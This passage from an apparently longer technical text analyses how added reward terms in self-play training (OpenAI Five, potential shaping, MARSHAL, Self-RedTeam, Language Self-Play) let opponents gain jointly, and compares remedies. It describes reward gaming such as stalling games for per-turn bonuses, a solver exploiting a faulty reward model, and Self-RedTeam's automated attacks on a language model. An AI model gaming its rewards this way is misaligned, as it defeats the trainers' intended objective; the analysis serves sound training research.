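
Both heroes prefer collecting gold to attacking, because attacking would also interrupt the attacker's own income. Neither team therefore has to trust the other or remember an earlier favour.

OpenAI Five's reward also shrinks its non-win terms as the game goes on, which weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it. Heroes grow stronger during a game, so later stages produce larger rewards, and training would otherwise concentrate on them. Berner and colleagues therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6^(T/10), where T is the game time in minutes. If the ten minutes of peace begin at minute 30, each hero gets about 4.1 for the gold instead of 24. The leading hero still gets more by waiting (8.6) than by winning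 at once (5).

### Subtracting the other team's reward

OpenAI's remedy was to subtract the other team's average reward from each hero's reward. OpenAI explained in 2018 that this was to prevent the agents from "finding positive-sum situations", but gave no example of agents that had found one. It is the opponent-subtracted form again, applied to game events instead of KL penalties. If r_i is the reward of hero i on team A, the hero receives

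r_i − (1/5) · Σ_{j on team B} r_j

and heroes on team B receive the same with the teams exchanged. Let R_A and R_B be the sums of the two teams' original rewards. Adding the formula over five heroes gives

Team A: R_A − R_B

Team B: R_B − R_A

The total is zero whatever happens in the game. The time factor does not disturb this, because it is the same for both teams at any moment. In the example, the returns become:

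| | Leading hero | Trailing hero | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win now | 5 − 0 = 5 | 0 − 5 = −5 | 0 |
| Collect gold, then fight | 28.5 − 24.5 = 4 | 24.5 − 28.5 = −4 | 0 |

The gold cancels and the leading team takes the win.

The subtraction also rewards each team for keeping the other from earning. If a team stops an enemy hero from collecting 100 gold, each of its five heroes gains 0.12. The team gains 0.6 in total, the same as it would get for collecting the 100 gold itself. Much of this incentive encourages good play, since denying an opponent gold is often useful in Dota 2. But the reward weights determine how much of its chance of winning a team should give up to do so. Winning instead of losing is worth 10 to each hero after the subtraction, or 50 to the team. Early in the game, a team could therefore increase its expected reward by giving up ten percentage points of its chance of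 winning to keep more than 833 gold from the enemy.

Subtracting the opposing team's average reward can also reward a team when its opponents incur a penalty meant only to aid their training. OpenAI Five's designers assigned heroes to random parts of the map to encourage exploration, and penalized a hero 0.15 for every second it spent elsewhere. After the subtraction, each opponent receives 0.03 for every such second. Berner and colleagues found that these assignments provided little benefit.

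Opponents can gain together even when all rewards sum to zero. Suppose one hero on each team collects gold worth 1, and the other eight collect nothing. Each collector receives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, while each of their teammates receives −0.2. The ten rewards sum to zero, but the two opposing collectors have both gained at their teammates' expense.

A separate setting, which OpenAI called team spirit, closes this gap. With team spirit τ, a hero keeps a share 1 − τ of its own reward and receives τ times its team's average. The two collectors then gain 0.8 · (1 − τ) each. Berner and colleagues raised τ from 0.3 to 1.0 during training, so the gain fell from 0.56 to 0. They introduced team spirit to balance clear individual feedback early in training against teamwork later, rather than to close this gap.

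OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, so subtraction is compatible with very strong play. How much it contributed is unknown, because Berner and colleagues report no run without it. They say the cost of experiments kept them from testing many of their choices separately. Their entropy bonus was in the loss, so the agents had no incentive to prolong games to collect it. Its weight fell from 0.01 to 0.001.

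### Potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping avoids the shared gain in a different way. When a seat gets a reward for reaching a better position, that reward is subtracted if the seat loses the position or when the game ends. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) presents the method as a response to well-known faults in other shaping rewards. For example, a learner that gets a bonus each time it enters an area, with no penalty for leaving, can maximize its reward by going in and out forever.

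The payment at each step is the change in the state's score Φ, also called its potential. Over three steps, with each payment discounted to the start of the game, the sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of every intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. A sum that collapses in this way is called telescoping. For a game of N steps, seat i's return becomes

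U_i + γ^N · Φ_i(s_N) − Φ_i(s₀)

where U_i is its return without shaping. If the potential of the final state is 0, only −Φ_i(s₀) remains, and neither seat can change the score of the starting position.

This holds for each seat separately, so the two seats' potentials do not have to cancel. If the outcome rewards add up to c, the total across both seats is c − Φ₀(s₀) − Φ₁(s₀) however the game goes. If games start from different positions, as after a random deal of cards, the total differs between deals but still does not depend on anyone's moves.

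In the gold example, suppose each hero's potential is 0.006 times the gold it has collected so far, with no discounting. Ten peaceful minutes still earn each hero a reward of 24, but when the game ends, the potential drops to 0 and each hero loses that 24. The leading hero therefore wins at once, because that is worth 5 and waiting is worth 4.5. Unlike subtraction, this method gives no extra reward for keeping gold from the enemy.

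*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) uses the telescoping sum to prove that this kind of shaping leaves the Nash equilibria of a game with several learners unchanged, however many of them receive it. The shaping shifts a learner's return by a constant, which cannot change which policy is best against given opponents. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) proves the same result with a separate potential for each player. It also proves a converse, that if a shaping reward based on states does not have the potential form, there may be a game in which it changes the equilibria, though this does not imply that it does harm in every game.

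The potential can also change during training, as Devlin and Kudenko showed in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*. The shaping rewards still cancel if the potential subtracted when the learner leaves a state is the one that state had when the learner entered it.

### How it can help without changing the goal

If shaping leaves the best policy alone, its benefit must lie in how quickly a learner finds that policy. With a final potential of 0, the reward-to-go from state s_t becomes

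G_t − Φ(s_t)

where G_t is the reward-to-go without shaping. The potential therefore acts as a baseline, and a useful one if Φ(s_t) is a good forecast of G_t. Ng and colleagues suggested using the value of the state under the best policy as its potential, where that is known, and *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes that this sped up learning in their grid-world test. A method that learns from one step at a time gets a different benefit. Devlin and Kudenko prove that shaping such a learner has the same effect as starting its value estimates at Φ.

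The whole bonus here amounts to a baseline, so it leaves nothing to remove. This differs from the shared bonus discussed earlier, which a baseline cannot remove.

Shaping can still influence which equilibrium the learners reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this on the earlier coordination game, but raised the safe branch's payoff from 5 to 9. The risky branch still paid 10 for matching actions and −10 otherwise. They ran each setting 100 times.

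| Added reward | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|
| None | Matching actions on the risky branch in 72% of cases |
| Potential that favours matching | Matching actions in 100% of cases |
| Potential that favours mismatching | Safe branch |
| Ordinary bonus for mismatching | Mismatching, for an outcome of −10 |

The misleading potential kept the agents from reaching the best outcome, but it could not make them settle on mismatching, because mismatching is not an equilibrium. The ordinary bonus could, because it gave 10 for entering the risky branch and 30 for mismatching. The total reward was then 10 + 30 − 10 = 30 for mismatching and only 10 + 10 = 20 for matching.

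The choice of equilibrium matters less in a two-player zero-sum game, because each player's expected return is the same in every equilibrium. It matters more if another added term gives the players a common interest. In the earlier left-or-right game, where entropy bonuses created three equilibria, a potential could lead the players to one of the two where they cooperate.

Potential-based shaping's guarantee about equilibria does not ensure fast learning. *ARMS* (2026), which constructs shaping rewards automatically for several learners, reports better results than potential-based shaping in several sparse-reward tasks. *SAT-MARL* (2020) notes that potential-based shaping can improve or worsen performance, depending on the task and the potential.

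OpenAI Five's rewards resemble potential-based shaping but lack its guarantee. The health reward comes close, since a hero is rewarded for gaining health and penalized for losing it. But a hero that spends or loses gold keeps the reward for collecting it, and accumulated rewards are not subtracted at the end of the game. The time factor also keeps gains and losses from canceling, because a hero that gains health early and loses the same amount later receives a larger reward than penalty.

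### When the payments do not cancel

The potential of a final state has to be 0, but a potential that counts pieces or gold is usually well above 0 when the game ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with one learner and two final states. The first state gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, moving to the first is worth 1,000γ and moving to the second is worth 100 + 10γ, so the learner prefers the worse state whenever γ is above about 0.1. Grześ also shows that a nonzero final potential can add a Nash equilibrium to a game with several learners.

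In self-play, a nonzero final potential brings back the original problem. If the code leaves each hero's potential at 24 when the game ends, the reward for gold is never subtracted, so both teams again prefer to collect gold without fighting.

Time limits cause the error even in code that handles wins and losses correctly. When training stops a game after a fixed number of steps, the last position is an ordinary one under the rules, so the code may not set its potential to 0. Suppose a win earns 1, a loss earns −1 and running out of time earns 0. Each seat's potential is 0.03 for every resource it holds. Both start with none and would hold ten at the time limit. The leading seat can instead force a finish, which it wins with probability 0.6. Without discounting, the returns are:

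| | Leading seat | Trailing seat |
|---|---|---|
| Play to a finish | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Run out of time, potential left at 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Run out of time, potential set to 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the error, both seats prefer to let the clock run down. Grześ's remedy is to use a potential of 0 for whatever state the game stops in, even if the same state keeps its usual potential when play continues. A trainer can limit the damage from a mistake by giving the seats opposite potentials, such as each seat's resources minus the other's. Any amount left over at the end then has opposite signs for the two seats, so it can still distort play but cannot reward both for stalling.

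The rule changes if a segment ends before the game does and the code adds a critic's estimate of the remaining return. A critic trained on shaped rewards predicts that return minus the current potential. The last shaping reward in the segment must therefore include the actual potential, to cancel the one the critic subtracts. Setting it to 0 would subtract from the seat's return a potential the seat still has.

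Shaping and training must also use the same discount factor. *SAT-MARL* used 1 for the shaping payments and 0.95 for learning in most of its experiments. The payments then add up to

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) · [Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + … + γ^(N−2)Φ(s_{N−1})]

when the final potential is 0. A seat in effect collects rent on its potential. With γ = 0.95, holding a potential of 1 earns 0.05 per step, before discounting, and both seats can collect this at once. *SAT-MARL* found that the mismatch made a negligible difference in its own tests, but those tests did not involve opponents who could gain by prolonging a contest.

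### Fading the rewards out

A trainer can also use shaping to teach basic skills and then withdraw it, a practice known as annealing. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated ants and humanoids in four physical contests. In the sumo contest, each wrestler tries to knock the other down or push it out of a ring. A wrestler that moves at random can hardly stand, let alone win, so Bansal and colleagues began with rewards for skills such as standing and walking. At step t a wrestler received

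α · s_t + (1 − α) · (outcome, if the contest ends at step t)

where s_t is the shaping reward. The weight α fell in a straight line from 1 to 0 over 500 training iterations, or about 205 million steps of experience. For a penalty shootout it took 1,000 iterations. Shaping was therefore active for only 10–15% of a typical training run.

Some of the shaping terms were zero-sum. In the shootout, the kicker's reward fell with the ball's distance from the goal, and the defender's reward rose by the same amount. In the sumo contest, however, each humanoid earned 5 for every timestep it stayed standing, so both could collect the bonus by not attacking.

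A calculation with these figures shows how strong the common interest was. Winning paid 1,000 and losing −1,000. A draw cost each side 1,000, so the outcome rewards were not constant-sum either, although they favoured a decisive contest. With the discount factor of 0.995, and leaving out the smaller costs for movement and distance from the centre, standing for N steps and then drawing is worth

1,000 · (α − 0.995^N)

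to each wrestler. An immediate fight between equals is worth 0 on average. For a contest of 500 steps, 0.995^N is 0.082, so both wrestlers do better by standing still until α falls below 0.082. That happens at about iteration 459 of 500. Once α reaches 0, standing still is worth −82 to each, and both have a reason to fight.

Bansal and colleagues also trained agents whose shaping rewards never faded, with the full outcome reward added on top. By the same calculation, a 500-step draw is then worth about 837 to each wrestler. The sumo agents learned only to stand and move toward the centre of the ring. In the shootout, the defender learned to stay upright but not to defend, and the kicker carried the ball toward the goal instead of kicking it. Agents trained with fading rewards clearly beat these agents in 800-game matches and needed less training.

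These results are consistent with a shared interest in avoiding a fight, but there may be a simpler explanation: a wrestler learns to stand because standing is easier than winning and earns a large reward whatever its opponent does. The opponents were also randomly chosen older versions, which could not adapt to a wrestler that avoided fighting. Bansal and colleagues did not test subtracting the opponent's standing bonus with everything else unchanged, which would have distinguished between the two explanations.

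Fading out the shaping reward works only if the remaining reward gives the agents a reason to abandon what they have learned. In sumo, the penalty for a draw gave them that reason. The two-legged robot described earlier kept doing the splits long after its entropy bonus had decayed, because that position still protected it from the penalty for falling. If a game has no penalty for a draw, two agents could get stuck in a similar way, because neither would gain much by starting a fight.

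*Emergent collective intelligence from massive-agent cooperation and competition* (2023) fades its rewards in three phases instead of gradually. It trains agents for Lux, a strategy game in which the side with more city tiles at the end wins.

1. Hand-written dense rewards teach basic skills.
2. The agents receive a reward only at the end, equal to plus or minus the square root of the difference in city tiles. A side that wins by nine tiles gets 3, and its opponent gets −3.
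3. The reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

The rewards in the second phase still give more information than the final result alone, but they sum to zero. Any common interest that the dense rewards created between the players therefore ends with the first phase, well before shaping ends.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* describes PIES, which lowers the weight of a shaping reward to zero in steps so that the learner finishes training on its original objective. OpenAI Five instead kept its intermediate rewards for all ten months of training and relied on subtracting the opposing team's reward.

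## Length, format and quality rewards for language models

A language model can find the right move and still lose because its reply is too long or the game engine cannot parse it. Trainers therefore often reward the form of a reply as well as the result of the game. These rewards are small, but both players usually receive them on every turn, so both can collect more by prolonging the game. Some projects don't use these rewards.

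### Training on the result alone

SPIRAL trains on the zero-sum outcome reward alone, with no length or format reward. Liu and colleagues also set the KL weights in both the reward and the loss to zero.

GAMESMITH keeps this reward for games that a language model writes. The model supplies only the functions that decide whether an action is legal, what state follows and who has won. A fixed template turns those verdicts into rewards, and the model cannot edit it. Li and colleagues also replay each new game to check that its rewards sum to zero. Their update does include a score V(s) for the position, with weight λ, but only as part of the baseline:

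advantage = R − b − λV(s)

where R is the seat's return and b is the estimate of its usual return. Like any such baseline, the score leaves the average update unchanged, so it gives neither seat a bonus.

SPIRAL reports how game length changes during training when no reward depends on it. The last column gives the model's average win rate against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Training step | Moves per game | Reasoning tokens per move | Games won by seat 0 | Wins against Gemini |
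|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.69 | 4,061 | 42.7% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 7.63 | 1,609 | 48.7% | 28.5% |
| 256 | 8.47 | 1,755 | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| 400 | 9.55 | 2,032 | 62.4% | 67.4% |

Games became more than five times as long while the model became much better at winning them, so longer games during training are weak evidence that two players are collecting a shared bonus. The model's reasoning became shorter without any length penalty.

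### Illegal moves

A game of tic-tac-toe takes at least five moves, so an average of 1.69 moves means that many of SPIRAL's early games ended prematurely, most likely after an illegal move. The paper does not state how such games are rewarded. They run on TextArena, a library of text games, which handles illegal moves. At step 0 the two seats' win rates add up to 100%, which suggests that the win went to the opponent of the seat that made the illegal move. GAMESMITH's template scores every game as zero-sum, so a seat that makes an illegal move can lose only as much as its opponent gains.

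Other rules are possible, and some of them change what a losing seat should do. Suppose a win earns 1 and a loss −1.

| Rule for an illegal move | Seat that made it | Opponent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It counts as a loss | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| The game is void | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the offender's reward changes | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Voiding the game after an illegal move keeps the rewards zero-sum, but it lets a player who is about to lose avoid the loss by writing nonsense. Under the last rule, an illegal move gives the losing player the same reward as an ordinary defeat but denies the opponent a win. Training then favors neither choice, so the policy can drift toward illegal moves, and the leading player may lose wins it has earned.

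Counting an illegal move as a loss avoids both problems, but it rewards a player for its opponent's formatting errors. In a negotiation game where the players send each other free text, a player could learn to write messages that make its opponent's next reply unreadable. This skill would help it win the game but would be useless elsewhere.

### MARSHAL's length and format rewards

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on three games. Tic-tac-toe and three-card Kuhn poker are competitive, while the third game is a small version of Hanabi, a card game in which both players share one score. They doubled the usual tic-tac-toe rewards to 2 for a win and −2 for a loss, so the gap between the best and worst results was 4 in all three games.

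On every turn a seat also earns 0.05 for a valid action, plus

0.5 · max(0, 1 − (l − 11) / 2,037)

where l is the length of its reply in tokens. The shortest reply in the right format has 11 tokens, and the reward reaches zero at 2,048. Yuan and colleagues call this term a penalty, but the published formula never gives a negative number. It is a bonus for brevity, and a seat collects it again on every turn.

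The table adds the two rewards and multiplies them by the number of moves in the shortest and longest possible games of tic-tac-toe.

| Tokens per reply | Length and format reward per turn | Both seats, five moves | Both seats, nine moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.550 | 2.75 | 4.95 |
| 200 | 0.504 | 2.52 | 4.53 |
| 1,700 | 0.135 | 0.68 | 1.22 |
| 2,048 or more | 0.050 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

With 200-token replies, a nine-move game gives the seats 2 more reward in total than a five-move game, as much as one seat earns by winning. But the model trained on tic-tac-toe averaged 1,700 tokens per reply, which reduces the difference to about 0.54. These differences are calculated from the published formulas. Yuan and colleagues do not report that their models prolonged games.

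The training method would give a seat credit for delaying a win, because a move's credit includes all of that seat's later rewards, without discounting. Suppose seat 0 holds a corner and the centre, and can complete the diagonal on the fifth move. If seat 1 has no threat of its own, seat 0 can often take another corner instead and threaten two lines at once. Seat 1 can block only one of them, so seat 0 still wins on the seventh move. The delay doesn't reduce seat 0's reward for winning, and it gives each seat one more turn's reward.

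Delaying until the ninth move may risk a draw. With b for the reward per turn and P for the chance of still winning, seat 0 gains 2b from its two extra turns and gives up an expected 2(1 − P). It prefers the delay when

P > 1 − b

At 1,700 tokens per reply, P must be above 86%. At 200 tokens, about 50% is enough.

Some indirect evidence comes from Yuan and colleagues, who trained models on tic-tac-toe with length-reward weights of 0, 0.5 and 1. Scores run from 0, for the worst play they observed, to 100, for perfect play. The tic-tac-toe opponents were search programs, and none of the models had trained on Hanabi.

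| Weight | Tic-tac-toe score | Small Hanabi score | Average reply, in tokens | Hanabi games lost to overlong replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.65 | 38.18 | 1,954 | 20.4% |
| 0.5 | 53.70 | 50.48 | 1,700 | 9.6% |
| 1 | 54.90 | 47.53 | 1,657 | 7.7% |

A model that had learned to give up wins for extra turns should do worse against a search program, but the tic-tac-toe scores did not decline. Those scores would not reveal harmless delays, such as the one that still wins on the seventh move. Doubling the weight also shortened replies by only 43 tokens, even though a player can write less without its opponent's help. If 200 training steps moved the model so little toward a reward it controls directly, they probably moved it even less toward one that depends on the length of the game. A trainer might still want the length reward, because losses to overlong replies halved in Hanabi.

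### The same reward in other conditions

In Kuhn poker, only seat 0 can earn an extra per-turn reward under MARSHAL. Seat 1 always has exactly one turn, while seat 0 gets a second turn only if it passes and seat 1 then bets. The extra reward encourages seat 0 to pass on its first turn. This is harmless at equilibrium, because Kuhn poker has an equilibrium in which seat 0 opens with a pass whatever its card.

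A constant can also reverse the incentive to prolong the game. Suppose the code penalized a seat for the tokens it used instead of rewarding it for those it saved, which would lower the length term by 0.5 on every turn. Each seat would still have the same incentive to shorten any one reply, but a 1,700-token reply would now earn a net reward of −0.365 after the format reward, so both seats would gain by finishing early. An entropy bonus and a KL penalty toward uniform play differ in the same way.

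MARSHAL's rule for invalid replies also works in that direction. An invalid reply subtracts 10 from the seat's reward and ends the game. The prompt states that the player will lose immediately, but the paper does not specify what the opponent receives. If 1% of a seat's replies are invalid, each extra turn carries an expected penalty of 0.1, which offsets most of the 0.135 reward for a 1,700-token reply. Above a failure rate of about 1.4%, the expected penalty exceeds that reward. Two copies of a model may therefore gain from short games early in training, when they make many errors, and from long games later.

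### Self-RedTeam: are added terms only constraints?

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies self-play to safety training. In its system, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker receives a harmful or benign seed prompt and rewrites it to trick the defender into a mistake. The defender replies once. A separate judge model then labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.

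| Event | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| The response is harmful | Gains | Loses |
| The response is harmless | Loses | Gains |
| The defender refuses a harmful prompt or answers a benign one | Loses | Gains |
| The defender refuses a benign prompt or answers a harmful one | Gains | Loses |
| The seat's own reply follows the required layout | Gains | Gains |
| The rewritten prompt keeps the seed's harmful or benign label | Gains | No effect |

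The benign seeds keep the defender from winning by refusing everything. A seat that breaks the layout loses the amount of its layout reward, and the attacker likewise loses reward if it changes the label. Each seat's reward also includes a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. This penalty stops accumulating at the end of the seat's own reply, so the attacker gets no credit for reducing the defender's penalty.

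Self-RedTeam made models harder to attack. On one set of adversarial prompts, the share that drew a harmful response from Qwen2.5-14B fell from 16.9% to 8.0%. Training only the defender, on a fixed set of attacks, reduced it to 12.2%. The paper's ablations vary which roles are trained and whether they reason privately, but not the weights of the layout and label rewards, so these results do not show how those rewards affected self-play.

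Liu, Jiang and colleagues also prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium answers every prompt safely. If some prompt drew an unsafe response, the attacker would always send that prompt, and the defender would then do better by refusing everything. The proof requires a zero-sum reward, but the layout and label rewards do not sum to zero across the two players. In an appendix, they treat these rewards as constraints on which policies the players may use. Within the permitted policies, only the zero-sum safety reward counts, and the layout and label rewards are a practical substitute for constraints that training cannot enforce exactly.

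Two points support this view. Each seat replies exactly once, so when both follow the layout every time, the layout rewards add the same total to every exchange. In the appendix, each penalty is a function of the penalized seat's policy, which makes it an own-policy term. If that were exactly right, the game would be strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game slightly different from the original at any penalty weight, so the argument would not need a heavy penalty.

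The attacker's layout and label rewards pass the own-policy test because the attacker writes before the defender does anything. The defender's layout reward fails it because a confusing prompt from the attacker can make the defender break the layout. The attacker earns nothing from doing this, though, and the defender has no later turn in which to reciprocate. Self-RedTeam therefore avoids the shared incentives that longer games can create, mainly because each player writes only once.

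In a game with more turns, the constraint argument would depend on how the trainer writes the reward. The appendix assumes a penalty that is zero for a seat that follows the required layout, whereas Self-RedTeam gives that seat a positive reward. The difference is a constant if each seat replies once, but a seat that followed the layout in ten replies would collect the reward ten times. Raising the reward's weight would then increase what both seats gain by continuing, without bringing the game any closer to a constrained zero-sum game.

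As written, the proof also does not apply to the constrained game, because it compares the equilibrium defender with one that refuses everything, and the appendix excludes defenders that refuse benign prompts. Replacing the always-refusing defender with one that refuses harmful prompts and answers benign ones harmlessly could fix this, provided the model can learn such a policy.

The weight of the penalty matters most for the label reward. Suppose the attacker disguises a harmful request so well that the judge labels the prompt benign, and the defender gives a harmful answer that the judge does recognise. Write h, f and v for the sizes of the harmfulness, refusal and label rewards. Leaving out the layout reward, the attacker receives:

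Disguised prompt, harmful answer: h − f − v

Plain harmful prompt, refused: −h − f + v

In the first line the attacker loses f because the defender answered a prompt labelled benign, and loses v because the label no longer matches the seed. The attacker therefore gets a higher reward for a successful disguised attack than for a failed plain one only if h is greater than v. A larger label penalty keeps the attacker closer to the permitted policies, which is its purpose in the appendix, but it also discourages attacks that the judge cannot recognise from the prompt. The guarantee covers only permitted attackers, so the defender could remain unsafe against those attacks.

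At the weight the researchers chose, the penalty did not always work. When they trained an attacker against a fixed defender, its prompts kept the seed's label markedly less often. They argue that their penalties were strong enough in self-play because the defender's rate of harmless responses settled near 100%. But that rate covers only the attacks the defender met, so it doesn't show whether the defender would handle attacks the reward discouraged.

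### Language Self-Play: a shared reward on purpose

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) deliberately adds a shared reward. One copy of the model, the Challenger, writes a query, and another, the Solver, answers it several times. A reward model scores the answers. In the zero-sum version, the Solver receives each answer's score and the Challenger receives the negative of the average score, so the Challenger learns to write queries that the Solver answers badly.

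In some runs, self-play degenerated into what the paper calls "adversarial nonsense". Often the Solver answered most queries in Python, whatever the question, because the reward model scored such answers highly. A zero-sum reward does not prevent this kind of error, since both players' rewards come from the same faulty score. Kuba and colleagues credit a KL penalty with keeping the Challenger from writing meaningless text.

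Their remedy was a quality score from 0 to 7, which the original model assigns to each query and answer together. Some points are for a clear query and others for a useful, well-written answer. The Solver's reward includes the score, and the Challenger's includes its average. If V is the average reward-model score and Q the average quality score, the expected returns are:

Solver: V + Q

Challenger: −V + Q

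The total is 2Q, which can range from 0 to 14. Kuba and colleagues state plainly that the game is then no longer zero-sum.

An example with invented scores shows how this can change the Challenger's choice.

| Query | V | Q | Challenger, without Q | Challenger, with Q | Solver, with Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard and unclear | 2 | 3 | −2 | 1 | 5 |
| Easy and clear | 4 | 6 | −4 | 2 | 10 |

Without the quality score, the Challenger earns a higher reward from the hard query, and adding the score makes the easy query better for both players. The Challenger is still rewarded for difficulty, but it does better with an easier query whenever the quality score rises by more than the reward-model score does. The balance therefore depends on how the two scores are scaled.

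Subtracting the opponent's quality score would make the game zero-sum again, but the average quality would then cancel from both returns, and the Challenger would again have no reason to write clear queries. The trainer wants both players to share an interest in good queries.

Kuba and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct through self-play, starting both from the original model and from a version already trained on Alpaca, an existing set of instructions. They compared the results with the original model on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o judges answers to a set of instructions. The original model wins about a third of comparisons with itself, since another third are ties.

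| Starting model | Before self-play | Zero-sum version | With the quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | About 33% | 40.1% | 40.6% |
| Model trained on instructions | 40.9% | 40.0% | 43.1% |

The gap in the first row is about four of AlpacaEval's 805 questions, too small to show that the quality score helped. The second row is more favourable, with much of the improvement coming on open-ended conversational questions. The win rate on those was 28.7% before self-play, 36.3% with the zero-sum version and 46.3% with the quality score. Self-play made the model worse on another group of questions, typical of what users ask chatbots.

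These win rates provide little evidence about the Python problem, which Kuba and colleagues encountered with a different reward model. They also don't show whether the score helps by giving the Solver better feedback or by giving the Challenger a reason to cooperate, because the experiment adds it to both players' rewards or to neither. Adding it only to the Solver's reward would show whether the shared interest matters.

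### When nearly every game ends the same way

Dividing returns by their standard deviation can let a small added term determine the whole update, as in the earlier KL example with two drawn games. With MARSHAL's rewards, the size of this effect depends heavily on the games' outcomes. Suppose a seat plays four games of tic-tac-toe that all end in draws after nine moves, and its length and format rewards total 0.66, 0.68, 0.68 and 0.70. The standard deviation is about 0.014, so dividing by it would turn a difference of 0.02 into 1.41.

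If the group instead contained two wins and two losses, worth 2 and −2, the standard deviation would be about 2 and the same difference of 0.02 would count for 0.01. In the group of draws, it counts for about 140 times as much. Good players nearly always draw at tic-tac-toe, so groups of draws would become the usual case as the model improved. Here all four games have the same number of moves, and the update would favour shorter replies. In a game where draws vary in length, it could favour longer draws for both seats.

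MARSHAL, SPIRAL and GAMESMITH avoid this by subtracting the average without dividing. A reward of 0.02 then stays 0.02 regardless of the results of other games. The protection is incomplete because the Adam optimiser, which MARSHAL and SPIRAL use, also divides its steps by the recent size of the gradients. When results stop varying and gradients shrink, Adam gradually enlarges whatever signal remains.

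Self-RedTeam does divide, separately for each role, and Liu, Jiang and colleagues found this important for training one model on two opposing rewards. They include the KL penalty in the return before dividing. If the penalty's weight is 0.01 and the replies' total log-ratios have a standard deviation of 5, the penalty has a standard deviation of 0.05. The next table shows how dividing affects such a term when the outcome is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss and does not depend on the term. The last column gives the share of groups of eight games in which every game has the same outcome.

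| Win rate | Standard deviation of the return | The 0.05 after division | Groups of eight with one outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.001 | 0.05 | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.602 | 0.08 | 43% |
| 99% | 0.205 | 0.24 | 92% |
| 99.9% | 0.081 | 0.62 | 99% |
| 100% | 0.050 | 1.00 | 100% |

The middle columns assume that a whole batch is divided by one number, which enlarges the rare losses and the added term by the same factor. Within that batch, a seat's trade-off between winning and the term therefore stays the same. The danger is that most batches soon contain few losses or none, while the term keeps producing full-sized updates.

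Dividing by the standard deviation within small groups also changes the trade-off between the added term and winning. At a win rate of 99%, 92% of groups of eight contain only wins, and division multiplies the added term by 20 in those groups. A group with one loss has a standard deviation of about 0.66, so division multiplies the loss by only 1.5. Across the whole batch, the added term then counts about 13 times as much against a loss as it would at its published weight.

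Self-RedTeam's defender reached a harmless-response rate near 100%, the range where this effect matters. Its refusal reward may still vary between games, so the table probably overstates the effect for that system. A trainer can check by recording the standard deviation of the outcome reward and of each added term separately, for each seat, throughout training.

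## Choosing a remedy and checking the result

If a trainer finds that an added term lets both seats gain together, the trainer has seven main options, including leaving the term alone.

| Remedy | What it restores | What it costs | Terms it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the opponent's term | A constant total in every game | Each seat gains by keeping its opponent's term low | Game events; entropy and KL terms over many moves |
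| Move the term from the reward to the loss | Moves get credit only for the outcome | The term still changes the choice in each state, and some estimates have the wrong gradient | Entropy and KL terms |
| Recast it as potential-based shaping | The equilibria of the original game | The trainer needs a score for every state, set to 0 when the game ends | Rewards for progress, such as material or gold |
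| Fade it out | The original game, by the end of training | Habits can outlast the term | Basic skills, exploration |
| Cap it below the smallest difference in outcome reward | A limit on how much of the outcome a seat will give up | A shared gain remains under the cap | Small format, length and exploration rewards |
| Replace it with a hard rule | A constant total, if the opponent gains what the offender loses | Little to learn from while nearly every reply breaks the rule | Legality, format, length limits |
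| Keep it | Nothing | Any guarantee that depends on a zero-sum game | Qualities the trainer wants from both seats |

The kind of term limits which remedies are available. Only a term computed from the policy's own probabilities can move to the loss, so rewards for gold or valid replies can't. Subtracting the opponent's term works for almost anything, because it requires only the term's value for each player. OpenAI Five used it for a long list of game events.

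Hongler and Emil (2025), in *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models*, build subtraction into the rules of a game. They study text games in which a player's reward depends on how probable a judge model finds certain strings. An operation they call zero-summing gives one player the negative of each reward given to another, which produces the opponent-subtracted form. In the paper's programming language, two of the players are always a zero-sum pair, so a game designer cannot reward one without subtracting the same amount from the other. This guarantee covers only rewards in the game's own code and does not apply to an entropy bonus or KL penalty that a training library adds later.

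### Caps and hard rules

Let C be the largest difference that an added term can make to one seat's return over a whole game. At an equilibrium of the game with the term, switching policies can't raise either seat's outcome reward by more than C, as with piKL's penalty.

If a win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, outcomes differ by at least 1, so any C below 1 stops a seat from trading a certain win for a certain draw. But with C = 0.2, a leader could still gain by taking a risk that lowers its chance of winning from 100% to 91%. A trainer who will accept a drop of at most five percentage points needs C = 0.1.

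The cap has to apply to the total over the whole game, because a reward of 0.05 per turn adds up to 1 after 20 turns. One solution is to reward only the turns that every complete game contains, which in tic-tac-toe means each seat's first two. Another is to give the average over a seat's turns instead of the sum, so that a seat whose replies are all valid receives the same reward in a short game as in a long one. Averaging leaves a small incentive to prolong the game after a mistake, because one bad reply in five lowers the average less than one in three.

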